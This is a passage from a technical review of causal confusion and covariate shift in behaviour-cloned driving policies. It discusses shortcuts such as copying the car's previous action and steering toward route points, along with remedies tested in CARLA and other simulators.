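The previous action can help predict the expert's next action without causing it. In MountainCar, it shared 0.654 bits of information with the next action, compared with 0.377 and 0.707 bits for the two real causes. A standard statistical method for finding causes in recorded data couldn't distinguish the previous action from the real causes. The method checks whether an input adds information about the expert's action beyond what the previous state and action provide. In MountainCar, the previous state and action determine the present state, so no input added more than 0.03 bits, and the method would have found no causes.

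In these tasks the researchers had added the nuisance variable themselves. For driving, they cited results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* by Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019). That team trained policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V on 2.5 million frames of driving by the game's navigation system. Each policy received a camera image and a view from above showing nearby cars and pedestrians. Some versions of this view also showed the ego vehicle's recent path. Each policy drove ten times in each of eight unfamiliar places. Perplexity measures how badly a policy predicts the expert's held-out actions, so lower is better.

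| View from above | Recent path | Perplexity | Distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the direction of travel | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |
| Facing the direction of travel | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| North at the top | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 2.46 |
| North at the top | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 6.60 |

Adding the recent path improved prediction but made driving much worse with both views. The collision rates have wide margins (6.49 ± 5.72 against 3.38 ± 2.55 in the first pair), but both pairs show the same pattern. The training data also included some recoveries, because Wang and colleagues had disturbed the expert's driving every 30 seconds.

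De Haan and colleagues regard these figures as strong evidence of causal misidentification, while Wang and colleagues had attributed them to behaviour cloning's tendency to overfit the expert's data. The figures fit either explanation. Adding a road map also shortened the distance between interventions, from 268.95 to 218.94 with the first view and from 235.85 to 213.79 with the second. Because a road map doesn't record past actions, extra input can evidently harm driving in other ways.

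Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *AutoFocus-IL*, recreated something close to the original brake-light example in CARLA by drawing the previous action on each camera image, with a red circle for braking and an arrow for steering. Driving scores fell even for their own method, which trains the network to focus on relevant objects. Its score out of 100 dropped from 62.4 to 44.7 on routes used in training and from 30.2 to 26.8 on new ones.

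### Searching for the right inputs

If the expert's causes are an unknown subset of the inputs, a developer can try policies that use different subsets and keep the one that works. With n inputs there are $2^n$ subsets, so de Haan and colleagues train a single network to cover all of them:

1. For each training example, draw a random mask G, a list of n zeros and ones. Blank out the inputs marked 0 and train the network to predict the expert's action from the remaining inputs and the mask: $\pi_G(X)=f_\phi([X\odot G,\,G])$.
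2. Pick a mask, let the corresponding policy act for one episode and record the total reward.
3. Fit a linear model to the rewards so far. It gives each input a weight w according to how much including that input raises the reward.
4. Draw the next mask with probability proportional to $e^{\langle w,G\rangle}$, which favours useful inputs. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the most probable mask.

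Thirty inputs allow about a billion masks, but the linear model needs only one weight for each input. A second version of the search uses an expert's labels instead of the reward. The expert labels the situations in which differently masked policies disagree most, and each mask's score depends on how well its policy matches those labels.

In MountainCar and Hopper, searching by acting identified the true causes and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of episodes. Searching with expert queries also identified the true causes. DAgger needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards. In the Atari games, searching by acting recovered the lost performance in Pong and UpNDown and part of it in Enduro, but expert queries didn't help. The search also outperformed a simpler remedy from ChauffeurNet, which randomly hides inputs during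 training but shows all of them when the trained policy runs.

The search requires each input to be either a cause or a nuisance, and pixels don't divide up this way. For the games, the researchers therefore first trained a network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, with a training term that encourages each number to describe a separate feature. This compression lowered performance somewhat even without the planted cue. They also tested inputs that were not separate by mixing MountainCar's three inputs so that each contained part of the previous action. The reward after the search fell from −137 to −145 when the search used acting and from −140 to −165 when it used expert queries (closer to zero is better).

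A street scene is much harder to divide into separate features than a game of Pong, and de Haan and colleagues left realistic driving to future work. Searching for the right inputs by running policies also means letting policies with the wrong inputs drive, which restricts this search to simulators.

### The objection that nothing is hidden

Spencer and colleagues accept that extra inputs can make a cloned policy drive badly, but they reject the causal diagnosis. The supposed confounder is the previous state and action, and the log contains both. Let $s_t$ be the policy's whole input. By the usual definition, input and action are confounded only if

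$$P(a_t\mid do(s_t))\neq P(a_t\mid s_t),$$

and Spencer and colleagues found no such difference in the experiments of 2019. Cloning should then recover the expert's rule, given unlimited data that include every combination of inputs and a policy class that contains the expert. In practice, data or networks are limited and some error remains. It becomes concentrated where it does most harm, because the learner relies on features that predict well in the log and shift once the policy drives. On this view the failure is covariate shift, made worse by feedback from the policy's own actions.

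The pedestrian example supports this. The whole input includes both the pedestrian and the light. The expert brakes in one logged decision where the pedestrian is in the way and the light is off, and doesn't brake in another where the road is clear and the light is on. Braking for the pedestrian gives no errors and braking for the light gives two, so a perfect learner chooses the pedestrian. The contrast between 0.95 and 0.02 appears only if one looks at the light alone.

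Now suppose the network misreads the pedestrian in 1 per cent of images. Braking for the pedestrian then gives about ten errors in 1,000 decisions, while braking for the light still gives two. Braking for the light now has the lower training error, even though no relevant information is missing from the images and the log shows the right rule.

Spencer and colleagues also trained their own policies with and without the previous action, using stronger optimisation and different networks. In MountainCar, where the 2019 study had found that including the previous action hurt performance, cloning scored −107.8 without it and −105.4 with it, while the expert scored −99.6. For two simulated walking robots, including the previous action lowered the average score by 13 and 17 per cent, but the scores varied so much that the difference may be due to chance. The effect is therefore avoidable in at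 least one of the original tasks. These runs didn't include the Atari games, where the policy has to find the relevant features in an image.

De Haan and colleagues found similar evidence when they tested GAIL, which, like MGAIL, uses a second network to evaluate the policy. GAIL learned equally well with and without the previous action in its input. It trains on the policy's own episodes, where following the wrong cue soon leads to behaviour unlike the expert's.

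The two diagnoses suggest different remedies. Spencer and colleagues propose keeping all the inputs and weighting each logged example by the density ratio $d_\pi(s)/d_E(s)$, estimated by running the policy in a simulator. In the example, a pedestrian with the light off occurs once in 1,000 decisions when the expert drives and 20 times when the light-following policy drives, so that one logged decision gets a weight of 20. Decisions with the light on get a weight of zero. Following the light now counts as 20 errors, while braking for the pedestrian still counts as about ten, so training favors the policy that brakes for the pedestrian. The weakness of this approach is that the result depends heavily on a single logged decision. Spencer and colleagues proved guarantees for it but couldn't show a gain on their easy benchmarks.

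They are right about the narrow question of confounding in these experiments, but the causal account is still useful for predicting which cue will stop working once the policy drives.

### Causes that the policy cannot observe

Both sides agree that cloning performs badly when the expert's actions depend on something the policy does not observe. Spencer and colleagues concede that this is true even with unlimited data.

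*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example based on drone recordings of a highway. The recordings show positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver also used. In a simplified version, every quantity is 0 or 1. Z is the visible traffic situation, and L is the tail light, which is unrelated to Z. The right action is 1 if Z and L agree and 0 if they differ. The expert always chooses correctly and gets a reward of 1. To someone who knows only Z, the expert's actions look like fair coin tosses. A perfect clone therefore chooses at random and gets an average reward of 0.5, which more recordings can't improve.

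They also proved that cloning is valid if the policy receives every input the expert used and no other hidden factor links the expert's action to the outcome. Spencer and colleagues cite this result in support of their case. A hidden cue does no harm if it affects the expert's action but not the outcome. For instance, a driver may tap the brake in time with the radio without making the trip safer. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the analysis to series of decisions. In its example, the driver hears a car horn that a camera-only log omits, so a policy may link the driver's reaction to something visible instead.

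*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from driving. The expert, a program that drives in CARLA, originally reacted even to pedestrians outside the student's camera view. The researchers made it ignore such road users, slow down at night and in heavy rain, and brake near visible hazards without relying on their exact speeds. With the same student network and the same amount of data, the student's driving score on routes of about 2 km rose from 22.5 to 34.1, although the expert drove no better than before. On routes of about 150 m, the score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. Some of the gain may come from the expert's greater caution, since the researchers changed its view and its driving style together.

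A policy can sometimes infer a hidden cause from earlier events in the drive, but cloning makes this treacherous. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, analysed a game with five levers. The expert knows which lever c is correct. The learner sees only the expert's pulls $a_i$ and an unreliable signal $o_i$ after each pull. In use, a cloned policy treats its own earlier pulls as the expert's and so estimates

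$$p(c\mid\text{history})\;\propto\;p(c)\prod_i \pi_E(a_i\mid c)\,P(o_i\mid a_i,c).$$

The factor $\pi_E$ shouldn't be there, because the policy pulled those levers without knowing c.

Suppose the expert is right 99 per cent of the time and the signal 80 per cent. The policy first pulls a random lever, which is wrong, and the signal correctly marks it as wrong. That should divide the odds on this lever by four. But the policy treats the pull as if the expert had made it, and the expert is almost always right, so the odds are also multiplied by 396. Together, the two factors multiply the odds by 99, and the policy pulls the same lever again with more confidence. In simulations by Swamy and colleagues, cloned policies that got stuck this way succeeded one time in five even after 2,000 pulls. A learner that discounted its own actions matched the expert whenever the signal carried any information.

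A similar pattern appeared in simulated running robots with a hidden target speed. Including five steps of history made cloned policies worse but caused no such sharp decline in policies trained with DAgger. In driving, the hidden information could be a warning about ice. An expert who has heard the warning drives slowly, but a policy without it sets off at normal speed, and its history then looks like that of an expert on a dry road.

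Some disturbances are hidden from the expert as well. A gust of wind might push the car sideways and tug at the steering wheel at the same time. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, write the recorded action as the expert's intended action plus such a disturbance. The recent history $h_t$ also bears the marks of the gust, so a policy that clones from history learns part of the disturbance as if the expert had intended it. If disturbances k steps apart are independent, history from k steps ago can't predict the current gust. The policy $\pi_h$ that best reproduces the expert's intentions from history then satisfies

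$$\mathbb{E}\big[a_t-\pi_h(h_t)\mid h_{t-k}\big]=0 ,$$

and their method searches for a policy that meets this condition. It needs no expert queries, but it becomes less reliable as k grows, because old history is a poor guide to the present.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses the same framework for the brake light, treating the road hazard as a hidden disturbance that causes both the light and the braking. The example fits the framework awkwardly because the driver brakes in response to the hazard, which a forward camera would usually show. If fog hid the hazard from the policy's camera but not from the driver, both sides would expect cloning to fail.

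### Two cases that strain the definition

For some experts, the previous action is a true cause of the next one. Suppose a driver starts braking when the gap to the car ahead falls below 20 m and releases the brake when it exceeds 30 m. Between those distances, the driver keeps braking if already braking and otherwise stays off the brake. Spencer and colleagues note that smooth control often needs this kind of dependence.

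A policy that keeps braking whenever it has just braked is still badly wrong at 40 m. But it relies on a true cause, so a definition that sorts inputs into causes and nuisances doesn't count it as confused. The search over masks would correctly keep the previous action as an input, so it wouldn't fix the error. A definition based on interventions is better because it catches the error: if someone briefly presses the brake at 40 m, the expert releases it but the policy keeps braking. Under this definition, confusion is a wrong response to a cue, whether or not the expert also uses that cue.

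Earlier camera frames are harder to deal with because comparing them with the current frame shows both how other cars are moving and what the ego vehicle has just been doing. A single image can show a car 20 m ahead but not how fast it is moving. If the next frame, a tenth of a second later, shows it 19.5 m away, the gap is closing at 5 m/s and would close in about four seconds at that rate. If the two frames are the policy's only source of other cars' speeds, removing the earlier one eliminates the shortcut but also makes those speeds a hidden cause.

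Removing only the ego vehicle's motion doesn't solve this, because a camera records relative motion, so the policy needs the ego vehicle's speed to calculate another car's speed. It also needs the ego vehicle's speed to decide when to brake, since a faster car should brake earlier. A developer therefore has to keep the history and check how the policy uses it, or add a sensor such as radar that measures other cars' motion more directly.

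### An experiment to tell confusion from drift

Both causal confusion and plain covariate shift can produce low held-out error followed by bad driving. Testing the policy on frames from the expert's own drives can help distinguish them, because the policy hasn't yet drifted in those frames. A policy that suffers only from covariate shift should do well throughout, while a confused policy should fail when the expert changes action, because the trace of the last action then indicates the wrong choice. The light-following policy is wrong in 0.2 per cent of all decisions, but these include every decision where the expert has just started or stopped braking.

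A further test changes only the trace, for example by switching on the brake light in images of a clear road. Any edit makes an image slightly unfamiliar, so the test also needs a control, such as an irrelevant symbol of the same size. If the policy brakes when the light is added but not when the symbol is added, it relies on the light. The test requires knowing which inputs should matter. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) determines this from physical geometry instead of statistics from the data, and audits a planner without retraining it.

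Training four policies, as in the robot experiments of Swamy and colleagues, would add evidence about the remedy. Two would use cloning and two DAgger, with one policy in each pair given history. If cloning fails equally with and without history while DAgger succeeds in both cases, drift is enough to explain the failure. If history harms the cloned policy but not the DAgger one, the cloned policy is misusing traces of its past actions. If DAgger succeeds only with history, the single frame lacks information the expert used.

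A policy can suffer from both causal confusion and covariate shift. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, trained simulated robots on tasks with hidden confounders. In one task, a robot crosses a maze using a compass disturbed by wind, and the wind changes between training and use. Across all tasks, ordinary cloning achieved 5.6 per cent of the expert's success rate, and cloning without the misleading inputs achieved 73.8 per cent. Even with the right inputs, success fell from 88.9 per cent of the expert's rate in a maze that takes about 300 steps to 71.2 per cent in one that takes about 700. In the longer maze, a robot followed the expert's path at first, then drifted and couldn't get back.

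## Shortcuts found in driving policies, and attempts to remove them

Most of the cues that mislead cloned driving policies are also useful. The car's current speed predicts its speed a moment later so well that a policy can learn to repeat it and make little use of information about the road. But a policy needs the car's speed to determine when to start braking. Some remedies remove such cues from the policy's input, which prevents reliance on them but also discards useful information. Others keep the cues and change the training to reduce the policy's reliance on them.

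### Standing still

If a log records ten decisions a second, a car that waits 30 seconds at a red light adds 300 examples. The expert stays still in 299 of them and starts moving in one. A policy that applies no throttle whenever its speed is zero matches the expert in 299 of the 300 examples, but it would never drive away from the first red light it stops at.

Codevilla, López and colleagues documented this inertia problem in the CARLA simulator in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019). Their policy received one camera image, the car's speed and a route command. A scripted expert with exact knowledge of the simulated world supplied 100 hours of driving, all in one town. Software sometimes pushed the expert's steering off course, so the data included recoveries from drift.

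Codevilla and colleagues built NoCrash, a benchmark with 25 routes, each driven with no, moderate and dense traffic. A drive succeeds only if the car reaches its destination in time without a significant collision. They trained models on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of data, and 10 hours gave the best results in most conditions. The table shows the percentage of successful drives for models trained on 10 and 100 hours.

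| Test conditions | No traffic, 10 h | No traffic, 100 h | Dense traffic, 10 h | Dense traffic, 100 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar town and weather | 97 | 96 | 43 | 42 |
| New weather | 99 | 99 | 47 | 38 |
| New town | 66 | 72 | 23 | 21 |
| New town and new weather | 91 | 55 | 25 | 13 |

The success rate fell most on empty roads, from 91 per cent for the 10-hour model to 55 per cent for the 100-hour model. The drop came from timeouts, which rose from 4 to 42 per cent of drives, while crashes fell slightly, from 5 to 3 per cent. Codevilla and colleagues counted a drive as an inertia failure if the car stood still without throttle for at least the last eight seconds. Averaged over four training runs, these failures became more common with more training data.

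The 100-hour model also ran more red lights than the 10-hour model in the new town and weather (78 per cent against 64 per cent), although it ran fewer in familiar conditions (27 per cent against 47 per cent). In new surroundings it therefore stopped too much in general but still ran most red lights, as one would expect of a policy whose stopping depends on its own speed.

More data sometimes helped. On empty roads in the new town with familiar weather, the 100-hour model did slightly better than the 10-hour model. The advantage of training on 10 hours also depended on starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Networks that started from random weights did best with 100 hours, although their inertia failures still increased with the amount of data.

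Codevilla and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of variety, since ordinary examples accumulate faster than new kinds of situations. This can't be the whole explanation, because more driving in the same town leaves the share of stationary examples about the same. They stopped training when the error on held-out recordings began to rise. A larger dataset may have delayed that point and given the network longer to learn a shortcut that lowers this error, but the experiments don't test this.

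To fix this, they made the network estimate the car's speed from the image as well as choose the controls. Both tasks share the same image-processing layers, which therefore have to pick up visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free road ahead or the colour of a traffic light. On empty roads in the new town and weather, success rose from 66 to 90 per cent, the largest gain in any condition. With familiar weather in the same town, it rose only from 60 to 66 per cent, and with moderate traffic in the new town and weather, from 54 to 56 per cent.

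The policy still receives its measured speed, so it loses no information and can still use the shortcut. Some cars continued to get stuck.

Chance also affects how strongly a policy relies on a shortcut. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same model 12 times with different random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the order of the examples. They report that success in dense traffic could vary by as much as 42 per cent, or 38 per cent with ImageNet pretraining. Of two models that differed only in their seed, one braked too little and ran into other cars, while the other tended to stop when there was no danger. A remedy tested on a single training run may therefore appear to work only because of a lucky seed.

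In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues hid the cue instead. They left steering to an existing imitation policy and trained a separate network to choose the speed. For this network's input, software compressed an image of the surrounding road users into 128 numbers, and a statistical test kept only those whose past values helped predict the expert's speed. This left two numbers, both related to the car in front.

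In the training town, the share of drives that ended in inertia fell from 40 per cent with the original policy to 6 per cent with causal selection, and collisions with other cars fell from 25 to 14 per cent. A version without selection, which used all 128 numbers, had inertia failures in 4 per cent of drives and collisions in 18 per cent. Selection therefore did not reduce inertia failures, and most of the gain probably came from choosing the speed without the car's own speed as an input. Selection helped more when the researchers adapted both versions to another town with 100 examples. Inertia and collisions together then accounted for 29 per cent of drives with selection and 38 per cent without it.

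The speed network also had no information about traffic lights. Samsami and colleagues considered this harmless because their towns were busy and there was usually another car ahead at a light. On an emptier road, the policy would have no input indicating that it should stop at a red light. Their simplest baseline, which always drove at constant speed, never got stuck but collided in 71 per cent of drives, so a low inertia rate alone does not show that a policy drives safely.

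### Continuing recent motion

The inertia problem is one form of the copycat problem, in which a policy continues whatever the car has just been doing. The copycat problem can also occur when the car is moving. KE:SAI notes that most recorded driving is uneventful, so current speed largely predicts future speed, and a policy that learns this pattern brakes too late when the car ahead slows down.

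ChauffeurNet's input included a trail of dots marking the ego vehicle's positions over the previous eight seconds. Bansal and colleagues warn that a network trained on such trails may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down, and would then fail to start braking when it drives the car itself. They therefore erased the trail, except for the current position, in half of the training examples, and removed long stationary stretches from the data.

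Every version of ChauffeurNet tested in the paper had this training, so the results don't show how much it helped. The paper also compares the final policy's driving with and without the stop sign in 20 simulated scenes, and with and without other vehicles in another 20. The policy behaved correctly every time, which is good evidence that it had learned to respond to stop signs and other vehicles.

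Hiding the trail in training doesn't guarantee this outcome, because the policy receives the full trail when it drives. A network could learn to rely on the scene when the trail is missing and extrapolate from the trail when it is present. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, this kind of random hiding worked less well than searching for the right inputs.

Hiding the trail also removes the network's only record of the car's speed. When Bansal and colleagues hid the trail in one example, the network's prediction of the next position spread out along the road, because the car could have been moving quickly or slowly.

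A more selective approach removes only the harmful part of the history. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, argue that copying arises only when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can recover past actions from its observations.

They first tested whether clones copy their own past actions. For six simulated robots, they trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. Its error was lower on the clones' runs than on the expert's in all six tasks, and about 38 times lower for a simulated humanoid. So the clones' actions were more repetitive than the expert's, and the more repetitive clones tended to earn less reward. Some clones trained to control a running robot never started moving.

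Their remedy trains three networks together. An encoder E compresses the recent observations into a short list of numbers $e_t$, and a decoder F predicts the expert's next action $a_t$ from it. A third network, the adversary D, receives $e_t$ and the correct next action, and tries to work out the previous action $a_{t-1}$. Training looks for

$$\min_{E,F}\,\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(F(e_t),a_t)-\alpha\,\ell(D(e_t,a_t),a_{t-1})\big],$$

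so the encoder has to help the decoder and defeat the adversary. The number α sets the balance between the two aims, and a further term limits how much information $e_t$ can carry in total.

The adversary receives the correct next action because the previous action is often the same, and removing every trace of the previous action would then make the next one hard to predict. While a car waits at a red light, both actions are "brake", so $e_t$ adds nothing to what the adversary can infer from the next action. When the light turns green, the next action is "accelerate" and the previous one was "brake". A trace of the earlier braking in $e_t$ would now help the adversary, so the encoder learns to discard it.

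This method hides part of the cue inside the network but keeps the observations, including the movement of other objects. The separation may not be clean, because the car's recent acceleration partly reveals its last action. Wen and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, not on driving.

A year later, Wen, Lin and colleagues wrote in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) that earlier remedies, from causal graphs to information bottlenecks, had failed to scale to realistic tasks with camera images. Their method keeps all of the policy's input and gives more weight in training to the moments when the expert's action changes.

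In the red-light example, repeating the previous action gives one error in 300 decisions. If the network misreads the light in 1 per cent of images, obeying the light gives about three errors, so copying has the lower loss. Giving the decision to move off 30 times the weight raises the loss to 30 for copying, but only to about 3.3 for obeying the light. Training then favours learning the light, even though the policy keeps its whole history.

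Wen and colleagues found that this weighting outperformed the earlier remedies on simulated robots with camera input, and that it let a CARLA policy use past frames effectively. However, it may also give extra weight to meaningless twitches of the steering wheel, since these are changes of action too.

NoCrash has since become a common test for such methods. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained on the 100 hours of driving recorded for the benchmark because the expert's actions in those recordings are smooth most of the time, and a policy can predict smooth actions well by copying the previous one.

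### Steering to route points

Many driving policies receive their route as a series of widely spaced points. The expert is always on the route during recording, so the expert's path nearly always leads towards the next point. A policy can therefore achieve a low training error by steering towards that point, which is easier to learn than steering according to the road layout. KE:SAI reports that policies trained this way steer towards the point even when it lies off the road.

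Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger described this *target point bias* in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023). Nguyen and colleagues say researchers have usually blamed it on a poor internal representation of the scene, but in their own experiments the bias persisted when that representation improved.

The starting policy typically failed in two ways. When the next point was far away or in an odd position, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the planned path broke into unusable pieces. When the point was in the neighbouring lane, the car steered hard towards it and ignored the traffic there. Both failures happened in clear weather with few other cars, so poor visibility didn't cause them.

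One cause was that the network received the route point only at its last stage, through a small component that could pass on little information about the scene. Nguyen and colleagues removed this component and fed in the point alongside the scene information. The average driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions, rose from 34.1 to 40.7 out of 100 on routes of about 2 km and from 84.9 to 87.3 on routes of about 150 m.

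The other cause was that a single point gives too little information about a manoeuvre with several steps, such as a lane change. Supplying the previous, current and next points raised the scores to 42.1 and 89.3, although the gain on the long routes is smaller than the variation between training runs. Unlike hiding, this remedy gives the policy more route information, so it has less need to aim straight at one point.

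Weakening the bias generally made infractions rarer, but the car left its route more often. The old policy had steered back to the next point after drifting, although its training data contained no recoveries, so the shortcut had been compensating for covariate shift. It was a poor substitute for learned recovery because the policy's speed didn't depend on the point, and the car could turn sharply at a speed that didn't suit the turn.

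### An expert who knows more than the learner

In CARLA, the expert follows a dense route while the policy receives only scattered points. Nguyen and colleagues call this *intent asymmetry*, and they identify two other differences between the expert's information and the policy's. *Visibility asymmetry* means the expert reacts to things outside the policy's view. *Uncertainty asymmetry* means the expert has the exact speeds and accelerations of other cars, so it can pass them with margins that would be dangerous for a policy that has to estimate those values.

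When the expert brakes for a pedestrian hidden from the camera, the network learns to link the braking to something visible instead. The remedy is to change the demonstrations. The new expert ignores hidden pedestrians, slows down in poor visibility, and considers only traffic lights within the camera's view. It also drives at the typical speed of nearby traffic when that is below the posted limit, because the policy doesn't receive the limit. When turning across oncoming traffic, it treats the other cars as larger than they are.

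Together, the two changes to the expert's knowledge produced the rise from 22.5 to 34.1 on the 2 km routes, a larger gain than either change to the route points. Changing the expert's knowledge takes no input away from the policy, but it requires an expert whose knowledge developers can edit. They can't stop a human driver from using what was visible in the mirror. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work with human demonstrations. With human logs, the nearest equivalent would be to give the policy more of what the driver could see and hear.

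The final model had more training data, a larger network and additional sensors. On the short routes it scored 95.2, close to the expert's 96.8, but it completed only 86.8 per cent of them without an infraction, compared with 96.6 per cent for the expert. On the 2 km routes it scored 62 and the expert scored 73.

The hardest test used routes averaging 12 km in a town absent from training. On a distance-adjusted version of the score, the final model scored 4.0, the earlier policy 2.1 and the original rule-based expert 58.5. Including that town in training raised the final model's score to 14.7, so unfamiliar surroundings explain only part of the gap. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap on the shorter benchmarks to the limits of cloning itself, such as compounding errors and the inability to recover after leaving the route.

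### Attending to the wrong object

Speed and route points are separate inputs that a developer can withhold or delay. A misleading object in a camera image is harder to isolate because it is a small patch among thousands of pixels, and developers may not know in advance which object is misleading.

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) introduces OREO, a method that hides whole objects at random. A network first learns to assign one of 512 codes to each region of an image, and regions with similar content tend to get the same code. While the policy trains, OREO drops each code with probability one half and blanks out every region that has a dropped code. The policy can't depend on any one kind of object, because that kind is missing half the time.

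The CARLA experiments compared OREO with plain cloning and with ordinary dropout, which blanks out individual units without regard to objects. The policies were trained on 150 demonstrations, and the table gives the percentage of successful drives.

| Task | Plain cloning | Ordinary dropout | OREO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 75 | 82 | 87 |
| One turn | 43 | 59 | 70 |
| Longer route | 17 | 30 | 36 |
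| Longer route with traffic | 18 | 26 | 30 |

Ordinary dropout accounts for more than half of the gain in every row, so a large part of the benefit comes from making the network rely on a wider range of features. On the two longer tasks, the further gain from hiding whole objects is no larger than the variation between training runs.

OREO doesn't distinguish causes from nuisance variables, so it also hides pedestrians and red lights. When a pedestrian is hidden, the label is still "brake", so the network has to predict braking from something else, as when the earlier CARLA expert braked for pedestrians outside the camera's view. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't identify causes, but defend attention to all objects as a reasonable substitute.

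Human drivers can provide some of the missing information through their eyes. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded 71 minutes of people driving in CARLA while a device under the monitor tracked their gaze. For each frame they made a map $g$ of where the driver was looking, with weaker contributions from the moments just before and after. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{cloning}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\,\|\hat g-g\|^2 ,$$

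where $\hat g$ is a map of the regions in which the policy's image network is most active, M is the number of pixels and λ sets the strength of the second term. Once trained, the policy drives without gaze data.

Driving scores were 8.2 per cent higher than with plain cloning on routes from the training data, and 8.5 per cent higher on routes with new combinations of weather and light. The abstract's figure of 76 per cent compares this improvement with that of the next best method. Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained only one model per method for this test, and given how much results on NoCrash varied with the seed, gains of this size are weak evidence. They also left OREO out of the driving test because it trained too slowly, so their results don't show which of the two methods drives better.

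The gaze term discourages activity in places where the driver didn't look, but it doesn't delete anything from the image. The model can therefore still use movement that people notice from the corner of an eye, which a strict match to their gaze would discard. The method can also keep irrelevant details, since drivers sometimes look at things that have no bearing on their driving. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say it doesn't address the copycat problem, which concerns when something happened more than where it appears.

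Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, locate the fault in the labels. Human paths wander slightly for reasons that nobody can recover from the recording, and a network that tries to explain the wandering may attach it to irrelevant features. They add three training signals based on what the policy's own perception network detects:

- Where the expert's path runs close to the centre of the target lane, the centre line replaces it as the path to learn.
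- The policy has to choose between the current lane and its neighbours, with the end of the expert's path indicating the right choice.
- A penalty applies when the planned path would overlap the predicted position of another road user.

The resulting policy had a driving score of 78.1 and a success rate of 48.6 per cent on the 150 m routes that Nguyen and colleagues also used. VAD, an earlier imitation model with a similar design, had a driving score of 42.4 and a success rate of 15.0 per cent. The next table shows success rates in two difficult kinds of scenario as the researchers added each signal.

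| Training signals | Merging | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 16.5% | 13.3% |
| With lane centres | 24.4% | 26.3% |
| With lane centres and lane choice | 23.8% | 44.4% |
| With all three | 35.0% | 73.3% |
| All three, without the imitation loss | 31.3% | 35.6% |

Surprisingly, the policy in the last row, which was trained without the ordinary imitation loss, still did better than one trained on imitation alone, even though its paths were more than three times as far from the expert's.

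These gains don't measure how much causal confusion the method removed. The overlap penalty penalizes collisions directly, as ChauffeurNet's collision loss did, and that would help even a policy with no shortcuts. The lane-centre signal also removes small departures that had a purpose, such as moving over to give a cyclist more room. The driving became rougher too, and the benchmark's comfort score fell from VAD's 46.0 to 12.4. Huang and colleagues add that the method depends on accurate perception, since a perception error now affects the training target as well as the input.

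### Withholding inputs until later in training

The order in which a network receives its inputs can also affect which ones it relies on. KE:SAI's recipe of November 2026 uses this against two shortcuts, the car's own speed and the route points:

1. In *pretraining*, the network learns only perception. It has to mark the road layout and draw boxes around objects in a view from above, using camera images.
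2. In *midtraining*, a planner joins the network and receives the car's speed. It learns to drive from the recordings without any route points.
3. In *posttraining*, the planner also receives up to three route points, 40, 60 and 80 m ahead. The image-processing part of the network stays fixed.

Posttraining drops each of the three route points with a probability of 91 per cent, so all three are missing in $0.91^3$, or 75 per cent, of the examples. The planner therefore still has to drive mostly from the scene, but it can use the points for choices the scene doesn't determine, such as which branch of a fork to take. The image network is frozen during this stage, so it can't lose features that the route points would make unnecessary.

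In this scheme, the planner learns to drive before it receives any route points, but it has the car's speed from the start of its own training. Pretraining gives it good information about the scene to use instead of relying on speed, but the planner can still extrapolate the speed.

The policy also receives a camera frame from one second earlier. Past frames made copying possible in the work of Wen and colleagues, but here the speed input already reveals most of the car's own motion. The extra frame mainly shows how everything else is moving, although combined with the speed it could also reveal recent acceleration.

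When route points are withheld, nothing in the input shows which branch of a fork the recorded driver took. The recipe therefore uses a diffusion planner, which can commit to one branch instead of averaging the two. The dropout is also so heavy that all three points are present in fewer than one in a thousand posttraining examples, so a policy that receives all three when deployed has been trained very little on that combination.

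With the same amount of computation, training the planner first without route points and then with them worked better than supplying them from the start. This supports delaying the route points but doesn't test delaying speed. In KE:SAI, the finished policy performed on a par with the best published policies on six benchmarks, using one set of weights. The comparison includes only policies that learned solely by imitating human driving, without closed-loop fine-tuning or adjustments for a particular benchmark.

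## Why recorded driving contains so little danger

A log of 1,800 hours, about the amount KE:SAI trained on, probably contains no crashes involving the recording car. A log of 80,000 hours, the amount used for NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, would contain about eight if its drivers crashed as often as the average American. Crashes are rare per mile, and competent drivers avoid the situations that lead to them. The people who collect and select recordings also tend to favour ordinary roads and clean data. A log also records the result of only one action in each situation, the one the driver took.

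### Expected crashes in a log

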